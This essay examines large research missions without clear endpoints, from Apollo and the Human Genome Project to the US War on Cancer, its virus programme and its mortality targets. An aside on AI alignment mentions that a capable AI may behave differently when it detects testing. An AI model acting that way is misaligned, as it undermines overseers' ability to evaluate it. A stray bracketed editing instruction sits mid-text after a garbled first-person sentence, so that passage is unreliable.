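# Large research programmes without a definable endpoint, from the War on Cancer to the Human Brain Project

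## What it means for a research mission to have no endpoint

A mission-driven research programme is a large, centrally funded programme that its backers justify by one stated goal rather than by the merits of its individual projects. Governments set up such programmes to get something specific, such as a weapon, a spacecraft or a cure for a disease, usually by a certain date. The two best-known examples are the American Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Project Apollo, which put people on the Moon in 1969. Policy experts who want public research to deal with climate change often propose a new Manhattan or Apollo, as the economists Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) noted in *Public R&D and social challenges*. Everybody could tell when the two original programmes were over, but most of their would-be successors have no such recognisable end.

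An endpoint is an outcome, specified in advance, that would lead informed people to agree that the programme has succeeded and can stop. Running out of money is not an endpoint, because a programme can end without anyone being able to say whether it worked. An admired result that nobody specified beforehand is not an endpoint either, because a programme with a large enough budget will almost always produce something people admire.

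### Three kinds of goal

Some missions aim at a specified deliverable, meaning a product described well enough in advance that anyone can check whether it exists. Examples are a working reactor and a genome sequence. The product may be late and cost twice the estimate, but there will be little dispute about whether it has been delivered.

Other programmes aim at an outcome target, a number to be reached by a set date by any means, such as halving the death rate from a disease within fifteen years. Such a target has an endpoint, and the measure can be perfectly clear. For deaths, statisticians use the age-adjusted death rate, which is deaths per 100,000 people, recalculated for a fixed age distribution so that an ageing population does not make a disease look deadlier than it was. But perhaps nobody knows which research would bring the number down. The number can also change for reasons unconnected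 with the research, such as a change in diet, which leaves it unclear how much credit or blame the programme deserves even when the target is plainly hit or missed.

An open-ended goal has no agreed test of completion. "Understanding the brain" is the standard example. Neuroscientists could work on it for a century and all agree that they had learned a great deal, but still have no finding that would end the work. Neuroscientists who disagree about whether a result counts as success are often disagreeing about what the goal meant.

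A funder can give an open-ended goal an endpoint by choosing a specific product to stand for it, such as a complete wiring diagram of one mouse brain in place of "understanding the brain". But the diagram might not lead to that understanding, so someone has to show that it would.

### Apollo and the Human Genome Project

On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy, in his *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs* (1961), asked the United States to commit itself to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to Earth" before the decade was out. He wanted an additional $7 billion to $9 billion for space over the next five years, according to the JFK Library (2020). Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon on 20 July 1969, and the crew returned safely to Earth.

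The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, was an international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its backers told Congress at the start that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end by 2005. It ended in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) from NHGRI, the US genome research institute that led the American part. The plan had called for sequencing 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome at 99.99% accuracy. The table of goals in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Research Goals* lists the coverage achieved as 99%.

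Three conditions made these programmes finishable: people already knew the underlying science, they had specified the product, and there was one public test. Apollo met them almost perfectly. In *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, the political scientist Logsdon (1970) traced how much work came before Kennedy's speech. NASA's planners had chosen a lunar landing as their long-range aim in 1959, and by February 1961 an internal task force had concluded that a landing by 1967 was feasible. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun thought it would take about ten times the performance of the Soviet rockets of the day, a daunting but measurable target. Logsdon concluded that the landing required no technological breakthroughs and faced no "knowledge barriers". Because the remaining problems were in engineering, Kennedy could expect a reliable answer when he asked engineers whether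 a landing was possible.

The Human Genome Project is a less clear-cut example. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended it in 1988, recalled in NHGRI's announcement that the committee's members had not been sure even 99.9% accuracy was possible. But they knew that DNA is a finite string of letters and that laboratories could already read short stretches of it. Sequencing still had to become faster and cheaper, and both speed and price can be measured. By November 2002 the sequencing centres were reading more than 1,400 million letters a year at under 9 cents each, against a planned 500 million at under 25 cents.

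"Finished" was also a convention. NHGRI defined it as fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, with gaps only where the technology of the time could not reliably read the DNA. Nearly 400 gaps remained in the gene-containing sequence. Almost two decades later, *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) filled in the remaining 8% of the genome and provided a gap-free sequence for every chromosome except Y. The 2003 announcement was still true, because the consortium had met the standard it had written down beforehand. An endpoint depends far more on agreeing in advance what counts as finished than on achieving a perfect result.

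### Why the Moon was the easy case

After the Moon landing, many commentators said that a country able to do this could do anything. Logsdon quotes a *New York Times* columnist who thought the same concentration of effort and control might bring similar success in some useful project on Earth, and campaigners for cancer research were soon asking for their own moon shot. NASA's chief, Thomas Paine, had been more careful. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* recounts that shortly before the launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought a group of poor families to confront Paine over the cost, and Paine replied that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play".

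The economist Richard Nelson developed that remark into a theory in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He asked why a society that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and decent schools to large parts of its own population. He partly blamed a lack of political will, but thought an important part of the trouble was that nobody had strong know-how for these problems, and that such know-how is hard to build without promising lines of inquiry or agreement on what success would be. The review *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, in Issues in Science and Technology (2021), explains that because Apollo's overall goal was clear, managers could break it into components and define success for each. Engineers could then tell without controversy which designs worked, and try again. Without agreement on how to test the whole, it is much harder to say what each part is for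 or when it is good enough.

Nelson later explained the mechanism in more detail in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002). He argued that a strong science helps people trying to improve a technology judge which approaches will probably work, and lets them test those approaches cheaply, with a wind tunnel, a pilot plant or a computer model, before they build anything at full scale. Computing has had both advantages while teaching has had neither, and Nelson doubted that the ability to educate children had advanced much in a hundred years.

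In the same paper, Nelson qualified this by arguing that progress can accumulate even where the science is weak, if practitioners can generate variations, recognise the better ones and copy them. Vaccination is the best example. Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson pointed out in a 2008 article, summarised by ASU News in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, that the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, not from a theory of immunity. People could see that it worked, and later researchers had a standard object to improve. No method of teaching reading has ever been so clearly shown to work. Being able to tell better from worse may therefore matter more than having a theory, which is a problem for any programme whose goal has no agreed test.

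Sarewitz and Nelson argued that funders should promise quick progress on a social problem only where a technology captures most of what causes the problem, its effects are clear by uncontroversial criteria, and there is already a technical core to refine. Elsewhere, funders should describe the work as building fundamental knowledge, with success possible only in the long run and a significant chance of failure, though this honest description is hard to promote.

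Foray and colleagues argued that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each aimed at a particular technological capability, and that reaching it ended the programme. The agency that paid for the technology was also its user, so nobody had to displace an existing industry or persuade millions of households or firms to adopt anything. Most present-day challenges are long-running and depend on many parties who pay for little of the research. Much of this contrast concerns adoption, so it is less relevant to a programme whose difficulty is that nobody knows how to achieve its goal. Their argument about uncertainty still applies to such a programme. When the promising paths are unclear, they argued, planners cannot lay out the whole effort in detail, and should support diverse and competing approaches under a central body that sets broad priorities and watches overall progress. They admitted that this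 is frustrating for whoever has to monitor it.

An argument about ghettos applies only in part to science, because interest groups defend their budgets and I have yet to see anyone defend poverty in the same way.

[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled and breaks into the first person. Replace it with "Only in part."]

Social problems set people's interests against each other, but almost everyone wants diseases cured. Nelson's argument about conflicting interests therefore mostly does not apply to laboratory research, though his argument about missing knowledge still does. Research can also supply the missing knowledge. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) counted medicine among the fields that had advanced greatly and education among those that had advanced little.

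### What an ambitious goal can still do

The economist Mariana Mazzucato, who advised the European Commission on research policy, offers the main reply to Nelson. In *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, Mazzucato (2018) argued that firms invest where they expect growth, and that a bold public goal changes what they expect. She argued that such a goal draws in private money and gets people from separate fields working on the same problem. Apollo needed new work in materials, food, medicine and computing, and by NASA's count it employed 400,000 Americans at one time. She adds that many of the spin-offs, such as integrated circuits, did not depend on the landing itself succeeding.

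Goals clearly attract people. But the figure of 400,000 people working on Apollo only measures effort, and according to Logsdon, Kennedy's budget director and one of his economic advisers both told the president that the money would bring greater benefits elsewhere. The spin-offs are also weak evidence, because any programme of that size will have some. They need to be compared with what the same engineers would otherwise have built.

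Mazzucato's criteria for choosing a mission, listed in *Governing missions*, include that it be "targeted, measurable, and time-bound". Her reply therefore supports ambitious goals that have endpoints, not vague ones. The case for an open-ended goal is more limited. If it is inspiring, it can bring money and talent into a neglected field before anyone knows quite how to use them. That may be well worth paying for, but the number of people working in the field is not a measure of whether the work is succeeding.

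### Who picks the questions, and how anyone judges progress

In investigator-initiated research, the scientists who apply for a grant choose the questions, whereas in directed research the funder chooses them and buys the work by contract or assigns it within a plan. Apollo almost had to be directed, because its builders could not have made a working spacecraft if each had pursued their own interests.

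Medicine has never settled whether to aim research directly at treatments or at understanding disease. Members of Congress and disease lobbies have long pressed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, for programmes focused narrowly on treatments. Many prominent biomedical scientists answer that nobody can identify an effective cure without first understanding the disease and the body it disrupts. Foray and colleagues, summarising work by Bhaven Sampat, report that the NIH pays for both but that its managers, themselves scientists, have traditionally favoured the second view. Industry has favoured it too, since companies use the basic findings and would rather not compete with cures developed by the government. Both camps have interests to protect, but there is also a real question about whether the funder knows enough to choose well.

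A milestone is an intermediate result with a date, used to judge whether a programme is on course. In a go/no-go review, funding stops unless the programme has passed a test agreed beforehand. The Human Genome Project's planners wanted a genetic map with 600 to 1,500 markers and had one with 3,000 by September 1994. They wanted 30,000 landmarks on a physical map and had 52,000 by October 1998. Work went so well that they revised the first five-year plan early, in 1993, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These milestones were good measures of progress because biologists knew how a map would help them assemble a sequence. A programme with an open-ended goal can meet every one of its equally precise milestones and still be no nearer its aim if the theory connecting them to the aim is wrong.

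Proxy indicators are looser still. They are counts of things such as papers, patents or users, which stand in for progress nobody can measure directly. NHGRI offered one in 2003, when it noted that scientists had known fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and now knew more than 1,400. Identifying those genes added real knowledge, but much more work was needed to turn it into treatments. The Human Genome Project's success depended little on this figure, because the project had promised a sequence and delivered it. When a programme's goal is open-ended, such counts may be the only numbers available, and researchers who know what the funder is counting have a strong incentive to produce more of it.

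### AI alignment as an open-ended goal

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system can score well in training while having learned something other than what its developers wanted.

AI alignment is more like understanding the brain than landing on the Moon, because researchers have no agreed test for whether they have solved it. A system that behaves well in every trial may still behave badly in a situation nobody tried, and a capable one may act differently when it can tell it is being tested. The intentions a system is meant to follow are often vague, and they conflict. A method that works on one system may also fail on a more capable successor. Researchers can specify deliverables, such as a tool that detects a particular kind of deception,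 but they disagree about whether any given set of tools would amount to alignment. Neuroscientists can leave their equivalent question open indefinitely, but AI developers have to decide, with or without a test, that each system they release is aligned well enough.

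## What the National Cancer Program did after 1971

The National Cancer Act, which President Richard Nixon signed in December 1971, put the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, in charge of a national cancer programme. The Panel of Consultants, a group of business leaders, doctors and scientists, had prompted the Act with its report to the Senate. The panel wanted the NCI's annual budget to reach $800 million to $1 billion by fiscal 1976. Congress appropriated $762 million for that year, close to the panel's target and more than three times the 1971 figure, as the political scientist Richard Rettig recorded in *Cancer Crusade* (1977).

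| Fiscal year | Ceiling set by Congress ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | NCI's share of NIH research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 233 | 19.7% |
| 1972 | 420 | 379 | 25.8% |
| 1973 | 530 | 492 | 28.7% |
| 1974 | 640 | 527 | 30.2% |
| 1975 | 804 | 692 | 33.8% |
| 1976 | 899 | 762 | 34.6% |
| 1977 | 1,074 | 815 | – |

The National Cancer Act of 1971 let the director of the National Cancer Institute send a budget request straight to the White House. The head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could comment on the request but not change it. This caused trouble because nobody between the institute and the president's budget office could weigh cancer against the rest of medicine. The budget of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the NIH institute closest to basic biology, rose from $160 million in 1971 to $187 million in 1976, which was a cut after inflation.

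In 1974 the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria charged on national television that the cancer programme was taking money from basic research, and The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, reported that members of NCI's own advisory board partly agreed. The programme's leaders replied, according to Rettig, that nobody could show the money had come from the other NIH institutes, and they lobbied for those institutes to grow too. They had a point, since nobody knows what Congress would have given the rest of the NIH without a cancer campaign.

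### The plan, the centres and the contracts

The panel had also called for a comprehensive national plan. NCI's staff started with the goal of reducing the incidence, morbidity and mortality of cancer, and divided it into seven objectives and 35 approaches. About 250 scientists in 40 panels then spent four months filling in the projects, and produced seven volumes. Rettig thought this was the largest planning effort ever undertaken in biomedical research.

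The plan helped officials explain the programme to Congress, but Rettig found that they hardly used it to run the programme from day to day. Arthur Upton, who directed NCI from 1977 to 1979, recalled in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of anniversary statements, that people often asked him why cancer research was not progressing like the Apollo programme. He told them that Apollo had been essentially an engineering project, whereas nobody could predict what further research cancer would need.

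The cancer centres were easier to deliver because they could be counted. The Act authorised fifteen "comprehensive" centres to combine research with advanced treatment and teach the latest methods to nearby doctors, and Congress removed the limit in 1974. Government auditors reviewed the first seventeen in 1976 and found them poorly spread across the country, because NCI had chosen institutions with established scientific reputations. They also found that the centres had not become the places where local doctors learned new methods.

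A separate cancer control programme was supposed to spread good practice more widely, and its budget grew from $5 million to $34 million in a year. The panel had often asserted that five-year survival would rise from one patient in three to one in two if every patient got the best existing care, but specialists disagreed about what that care was.

The most contentious question was how much research NCI should direct through contracts and how much it should leave to scientists applying for grants. In 1972 the institute divided its money about equally between the two. By 1974 grants received 55 per cent, and NCI's director, Frank Rauscher, was publicly assuring scientists that he had heard their concerns, many of which were about a single programme.

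### The Virus Cancer Program

The virus programme was older than the Act and grew out of research on animals. In 1953 Ludwik Gross showed that a virus could transmit leukaemia between mice, and other researchers soon found more viruses that caused tumours in animals. If viruses also caused some human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them, as one had just done for polio. Carl Baker, a former director of NCI, writes in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that the institute's staff set out to discover whether any human tumours were viral and, if so, to develop vaccines.

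The National Cancer Institute at first funded research through grants. In the early 1960s it adopted a form of systems planning called the "Convergence Technique", in which managers defined the objectives and used contracts to buy the work. Some of this work was badly needed, because laboratories were using mislabelled and contaminated cell lines and no single grant-holder had much reason to clean up everyone's supplies.

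By the early 1970s the programme was spending $42 million a year, roughly a tenth of NCI's budget, on 131 contracts averaging about $320,000 each. The institute spent $7 million on about 100 virology grants outside the programme, an average of about $70,000 each. Complaints from scientists, including some inside NCI, led the advisory board to appoint a review committee in 1973 under Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University.

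Zinder's committee reported in March 1974. It had no quarrel with the science, or with the amount of money, and thought it probable that viruses caused some human cancers. It objected to the vaccine goal, because researchers understood so little about how cancer starts that polio was a poor guide. It also objected to how the staff handed out the money. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* listed the findings:

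- Most members of the groups that reviewed contracts held generous contracts themselves.
- Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work.
- NCI scientists were writing contracts for outside firms to support their own laboratory research.
- Renewal was almost automatic, which the committee partly blamed for the poor quality of some of the work.

The committee charged that the programme's targets had grown vague since 1964 while its funds kept rising, and that it now seemed "to have become an end in itself". Without a clear target, almost any competent virology could count as relevant, so reviewers had little ground for refusing to renew a contract. The people judging relevance were often being paid by the programme themselves.

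Zinder and his colleagues wanted NCI to end every existing contract within three years, open the field to competition, and give outsiders a majority on the review groups. They would have kept the central supply of viruses, cells and animals, and some screening work that could never have won a grant. They were "quite sure" that more laboratories competing for the same money would have achieved much more, but this was an expert judgement that they had no comparison to test against.

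The programme's managers answered in June 1974 (Cancer History Project, 1974). They denied ever having expected a quick solution and pointed out that fourteen reviewers voted on each project by secret ballot. They added that the contracts supported 2,290 people, who had produced 1,183 publications in a year. These figures are proxy indicators and do not measure progress towards a vaccine. The managers conceded little on the main recommendation, arguing that Congress had told them to pursue a specified objective and that the law let them do so only through contracts.

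NCI changed its review process by setting up an outside advisory committee and a new panel of scientific reviewers. More than half of the reviewers at any meeting had to come from outside the NIH. A subcommittee of the advisory board approved the changes in June 1975, and NCI also tightened its review of contracts in other programmes.

### What came out of the virus work

The programme never produced the general cancer vaccine its founders had hoped for, but research on tumour viruses, some of it done under these contracts, changed biology.

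In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that some tumour viruses use to copy their RNA into DNA, the opposite of the usual direction. It became a standard laboratory tool. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that the cancer-causing gene of a chicken virus was a copy of a gene found in healthy cells. Mutations can turn such genes into oncogenes, which can cause cancer. Research on tumour viruses therefore helped to explain how most cancers develop without a virus.

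The French team that found HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in 1983 detected it by looking for the activity of reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that retroviruses rely on. Baker quotes Anthony Fauci, who long headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, tracing what scientists knew about AIDS to earlier work on viral genes and cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told NCI's director in 1982 that the programme's reputation as a failure was an "unfair public misconception". Rauscher said in his 1991 anniversary statement that oncogenes might be among the programme's most important legacies.

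Baker and Rauscher had both helped to build the programme, so neither was neutral. Reverse transcriptase was discovered before the Act, so the Act cannot be credited with it. As with Apollo's spin-offs, the programme's results should be compared with what the money would otherwise have bought, and Zinder's committee believed open competition would have bought more. The best argument for the contracts is probably that they provided the standardised cells, viruses and reagents that Baker describes and that Zinder wanted to keep.

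The original premise, that viruses cause cancer in humans, was also reasonable. Papillomaviruses cause nearly all cervical cancers, and a vaccine against them became available in 2006. A reviewer in 1974 could not have known whether the programme was pursuing a mistaken idea or one that would take another thirty years to produce results.

### "We are losing the war against cancer"

Rettig argued in 1977 that the public could fairly judge the whole programme by whether fewer people got cancer and died of it, because its backers had told Congress that major advances were close. Some had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. Vincent DeVita, NCI's director from 1980 to 1988, later wrote that this hope "was too optimistic, and everyone knew that", but Congress had heard more about the hope than about the doubts.

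The statistical reckoning came in May 1986 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. John Bailar and Elaine Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, took the national death-certificate records for 1950 to 1982 and asked which single number best measured progress. They chose the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. Their figures show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
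|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths, 1962 to 1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, 1962 to 1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Age-adjusted death rate, 1962 to 1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| Five-year relative survival, white patients diagnosed in 1973 and 1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5.1% |

Relative survival compares patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population, to exclude deaths from other causes. NCI was making steady progress by that measure but losing by the death rate, and Bailar and Smith wrote that the 35-year effort to improve treatment "must be judged a qualified failure". They wanted more of the money spent on prevention, even at the expense of research on treatment.

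The obvious objection was that smoking was driving up lung cancer deaths, which was not the fault of any cancer programme. When Bailar and Smith excluded lung cancer, the 8 percent rise in the death rate since 1950 became a 13 percent fall. They then also excluded stomach and cervical cancer, which had been declining for reasons mostly unrelated to treatment, and the remaining rate barely changed, from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. James Holland, a pioneer of chemotherapy, objected that anyone making such exclusions should also remove the other cancers that smoking causes, such as those of the mouth and bladder. He was right that the exclusions were somewhat arbitrary, but none of the versions showed the sort of victory people had expected.

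NCI's leaders were furious. DeVita and David Korn of Stanford wrote to the journal that many people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975 or earlier, before the new money could have helped them. Peter Greenwald, who ran NCI's prevention division, made the same argument, saying that 18 percent of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972. Holland said the cures "just haven't come out of the computer yet", according to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986). But Lewis Kuller, a member of Greenwald's own advisory board, said Bailar was right and that prevention was not getting its due.

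Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas objected in the journal's letters that a single adjusted rate hides differences between age groups. Between 1950 and 1980 the cancer death rate fell by 31 percent among people aged 30 to 34 and rose by 21 percent among those aged 65 to 69. Excluding lung, stomach and cervical cancer, the rate fell in every age group below 65. Part of the rise among older people might reflect better diagnosis, since doctors in 1950 more often attributed old people's deaths to senility. This is a good argument against judging treatment by the overall rate, but a weaker defence of the programme, because most people who die of cancer are old.

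### How survival can rise while just as many people die

The two sides were reading measures that can move in opposite directions without anyone making a mistake.

Suppose 100 people have a tumour that will kill each of them at 70. If doctors diagnose them when symptoms appear at 67, they live three more years, and five-year survival is zero. Now suppose a screening test finds the same tumours at 63 and treatment does nothing. Everyone still dies at 70, but they live seven years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100 percent. Earlier diagnosis has lengthened measured survival without postponing any deaths, an effect called lead-time bias.

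Screening can also find growths that would never have harmed anyone. Suppose 100 people a year develop a dangerous cancer and 40 of them are alive five years later. A new test then finds harmless growths in 50 other people, which pathologists also label cancer. Five-year survival rises from 40 percent to 60 percent, or 90 of 150 patients, although the number of deaths is still 60.

Bailar and Smith thought something like this was happening with breast, prostate and lung cancer. In lung screening trials, the screened group had more cancers detected than a randomly chosen comparison group, at earlier stages and with much better survival, but its death rate was hardly any lower.

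But the death rate can mislead too. If the number of people who get a cancer rises from 100 to 150 while better treatment raises genuine survival from 40 to 50 percent, deaths rise from 60 to 75 even though treatment has improved. The rate is also slow to reflect progress, as DeVita complained. Greenwald's best point was that gains in clinical trials had usually shown up later in the death rate. A randomised trial of two treatments largely avoids lead-time bias, because researchers follow similar patients from the same starting point. Trials are therefore the better test of whether a treatment works, and the death rate is useful for judging whether it has made much difference to the country.

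### The second round, in 1997

NCI had by then adopted the age-adjusted death rate for its own goal of halving cancer mortality by 2000. In 1990, a committee that NCI convened at the Senate's request concluded that direct measures such as deaths should be central to any assessment. In *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), Bailar and Heather Gornik repeated the exercise for 1970 to 1994, adjusting the rates to the 1990 population. The death rate had risen 6 percent over the period, from 189.6 to 200.9 per 100,000, although it had fallen 1 percent from its 1991 peak of 203.0.

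The age split that the critics had noticed was now very clear. Since 1970, cancer mortality had fallen by about a quarter among people under 55 and risen by 15 to 20 percent among older people. Deaths from the main childhood cancers had roughly halved, which Bailar and Gornik credited entirely to treatment, but children accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993. They argued that most of the other changes came from earlier detection or from shifts in how many people got cancer, and they stood by the 1986 verdict.

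The National Cancer Institute (1997) pointed out that it had calculated a 2.6 percent fall in cancer mortality, against Bailar and Gornik's 1 percent. Some of this gap probably arose because NCI adjusted its rates to the younger population of 1970, which gave more weight to the ages at which death rates were falling. NCI's new director, Richard Klausner (1997), told senators that everyone at least agreed on the main point, that cancer mortality had begun to fall after rising all century.

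The two camps still disagreed about what to fund. Barnett Kramer of NCI argued in Relias Media's *Prevention, not treatment, lowers death rates for cancer* that no single approach suits every cancer. He credited treatment with nearly all the fall in testicular and childhood cancer deaths, and prevention with nearly all the fall in lung cancer deaths. Bailar suggested giving two-thirds of NCI's budget to prevention. When The Cancer Letter asked where the fraction came from, he called it a "rubber number". He had shown that treatment had disappointed, but not that prevention research would do better. He and Gornik admitted that nobody yet knew how to prevent most cancers.

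### The fall since 1991, and who gets the credit

Bailar and Gornik had predicted that the decline would continue, because Americans had been giving up smoking for decades, and it did. The age-adjusted death rate fell by 34 percent between 1991 and 2023, averting more than 4.5 million deaths, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Cancer in 2025* (2025). Five-year relative survival rose from 49 percent for people diagnosed in 1975–77 to 70 percent for those diagnosed in 2015–21. Measuring survival from an earlier diagnosis and counting harmless tumours may have inflated the survival gain, but neither can explain the fall in the death rate.

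AACR, which lobbies for research funding and might be expected to credit laboratory research, attributes the decline largely to less smoking. Better detection and treatment of lung cancer have sped up the decline in recent years. Breast cancer mortality fell by 44 percent between 1989 and 2022 because of mammography and better drugs. The clearest evidence for treatment comes from leukaemia, melanoma and kidney cancer, where death rates have fallen even though more people are getting these cancers. Progress elsewhere has been poor. Only 6 percent of patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, survive five years, and no new drug in nearly 25 years has shown promise of extending their lives.

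The best-known figure for cancer deaths averted between 1975 and 2020 is 5.94 million. AACR's *Executive Summary* (2025) credits all of them to tobacco control, screening and vaccination, but the study that produced the figure also counted treatment. Katrina Goddard of NCI led the study, which covered five common cancers. Her team attributed about eight in ten of the averted deaths to prevention and screening, and more than half of the total to reduced smoking alone.

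It is hard to give the 1971 programme most of the credit for the decline in cancer deaths, because the biggest single cause was a fall in smoking, which the programme had neglected. Greenwald himself traced the first downturn in lung cancer deaths among white men to a decline in smoking that began in 1953. Taxes, public warnings and smoking bans caused much of the later decline. In 1986 Kuller called the NIH's spending on smoking "ridiculous" given the size of the problem.

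The National Cancer Act has a stronger claim to credit for better treatment. DeVita argued that the Act's money expanded the clinical trials and cancer centres that improved care for breast and colorectal cancer. He also wrote that in the 1980s NCI, with about a quarter of the NIH's budget, was paying for half of the country's molecular biology. Many of the newer drugs depend on that biology. But Jonathan Rhoads, who chaired NCI's advisory board in the 1970s, acknowledged that much of the progress against Hodgkin's disease and leukaemia came just before the Act and helped to win support for it. NCI already had $233 million a year in 1971, and its budget would presumably have grown anyway, so the Act can claim credit only for what the extra money added.

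Countries that passed no such Act do not provide a clean comparison with the United States. World Health Organization researchers, in a letter to the journal about *Progress Against Cancer?*, reported that across 28 developed countries between 1960 and 1980, cancer mortality rose by 19 percent among men and fell by 2 percent among women, with lung cancer dominating the trend. They drew essentially the same conclusions as Bailar and Smith had for the United States. But 1980 was too early to see much benefit from research begun in the 1970s, and by the time the benefits arrived, doctors everywhere were using drugs and methods that Americans had helped to pay for. The Act's share of the 34 percent is therefore a matter of judgement, and is probably less than half.

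## Numerical targets for cancer, from the year-2000 goal to the Cancer Moonshots

The National Cancer Act set no numerical target for the cancer programme. NCI chose one in the mid-1980s, halving the cancer death rate by 2000, and its later directors and the White House have since announced three more. People can use such a target to judge whether an open-ended mission has succeeded only if they also have some idea of what would have happened without the mission.

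### Half by 2000

The year-2000 goal was the most carefully planned of the four. NCI's staff drafted it from the recommendations of four committees under Lester Breslow, a cancer control researcher at UCLA, and the institute's advisory board approved it in 1985. The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* printed long extracts. The planners assumed no breakthroughs. They expected treatment to keep improving gradually, and thought that most of the gain would come from applying what doctors already knew. They also put a number on each step:

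| What had to change | Level in the early 1980s | Target for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who smoke | 33.8% | 15% or less |
| Fat eaten per person per day | 160 g | 100 g |
| People who are obese | 20% | 5% |
| Women aged 40 to 70 having a yearly mammogram | 15% | 80% |
| Women aged 40 to 70 having a Pap smear every three years | 57% | 85% |

In *The Next Fifteen Years*, NCI's director, DeVita, explained where the reduction in the cancer death rate would come from. Halving the proportion of smokers by 1990 would cut the rate by 15 percent, and fuller screening for breast and cervical cancer would cut it by 3 percent. Giving every patient the best existing treatment would cut it by another 10 to 15 percent, and advances already in sight by 10 percent. These add up to 38 to 43 percent, so the rest of the year-2000 target presumably had to come from diet. But the planners cited an estimate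 that diet might account for anything from 10 to 70 percent of cancer deaths, and trials had not yet shown that changing what people ate would prevent any.

The goal also had two baselines. The planners promised to cut the death rate to half the level then projected for 2000, which allowed for a continuing rise in lung cancer among people who had already smoked for decades. DeVita promised to cut it to half the 1980 rate. Suppose the rate was 180 in 1980 and projected to reach 200 in 2000. The planners' target would be 100 and DeVita's would be 90, so a fall to 95 would meet only the planners' target.

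Halving the cancer death rate in 15 years would have required a fall of about 4.5 percent a year, and in the mid-1980s the rate was still rising. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), Bailar and Smith extended one of their graphs to 2000 and marked NCI's target on it. Reaching the target would have required a "precipitous and unprecedented decline", which they did not think realistic.

NCI could attribute any shortfall to underfunding, because it had said from the start that it would need about $2 billion a year by 1990, and Congress gave it roughly $1.6 billion. Progress was also hard to check along the way. *Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow, But NCAB Says It's Too Early* (The Cancer Letter, 1990) reports that in January 1990, a third of the way through, the advisory board heard that progress was slow and replied that it was too early to judge, since the figures stopped at 1987. The board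 had a point, but a target that nobody can assess until most of the time has gone is not much use for steering a programme.

By the mid-1990s the country was clearly going to miss the goal (Friedman 2009, *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control*). NCI had stopped mentioning it well before 2000. After peaking in 1991, the death rate fell by less than 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade (*Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*, Issues in Science and Technology). Even in 2006 it was only 21 percent below its peak for men and 12 percent for women (Jemal, Ward and Thun 2010, *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*).

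The intermediate targets help explain the failure. About 23 percent of American adults still smoked in 2000, and obesity had risen to about 30 percent of adults. NCI could study smoking and publicise the results, but it could not tax cigarettes or ban them from restaurants, so much of its plan depended on other people's decisions.

The federal health department had meanwhile set a much easier target for the same year, a cancer death rate of no more than 130 per 100,000. The rate in 1987 was about 133. (These figures are lower than Bailar's because the department adjusted them to the younger population of 1940.) The country met this target by 1995, according to the department's progress review for Healthy People 2000, but it missed the other official target.

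### No suffering or death by 2015

The next two directors of NCI, Samuel Broder and Richard Klausner, set no deadlines for curing cancer. Andrew von Eschenbach, a surgeon who took over in 2002, went much further than DeVita had. In February 2003 he told the advisory board that NCI's goal was to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He meant that doctors would prevent many cases and control the others, so that people lived with cancer as they do with diabetes, not that cancer itself would disappear. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003) reported that the board members asked him about grant funding and did not discuss the goal.

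This time von Eschenbach argued from exponential growth, with no table of assumptions. He compared cancer research to computer chips, whose transistor count doubles about every two years. He told NCI's own interviewer, in a piece titled *2015* (Miller, 2003), that a penny doubled every day is worth only 64 cents after a week but more than $5 million after 30 days. He said knowledge of cancer was growing in the same way and was already past the slow early stage. As evidence, he cited the number of published papers on cancer, which had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million.

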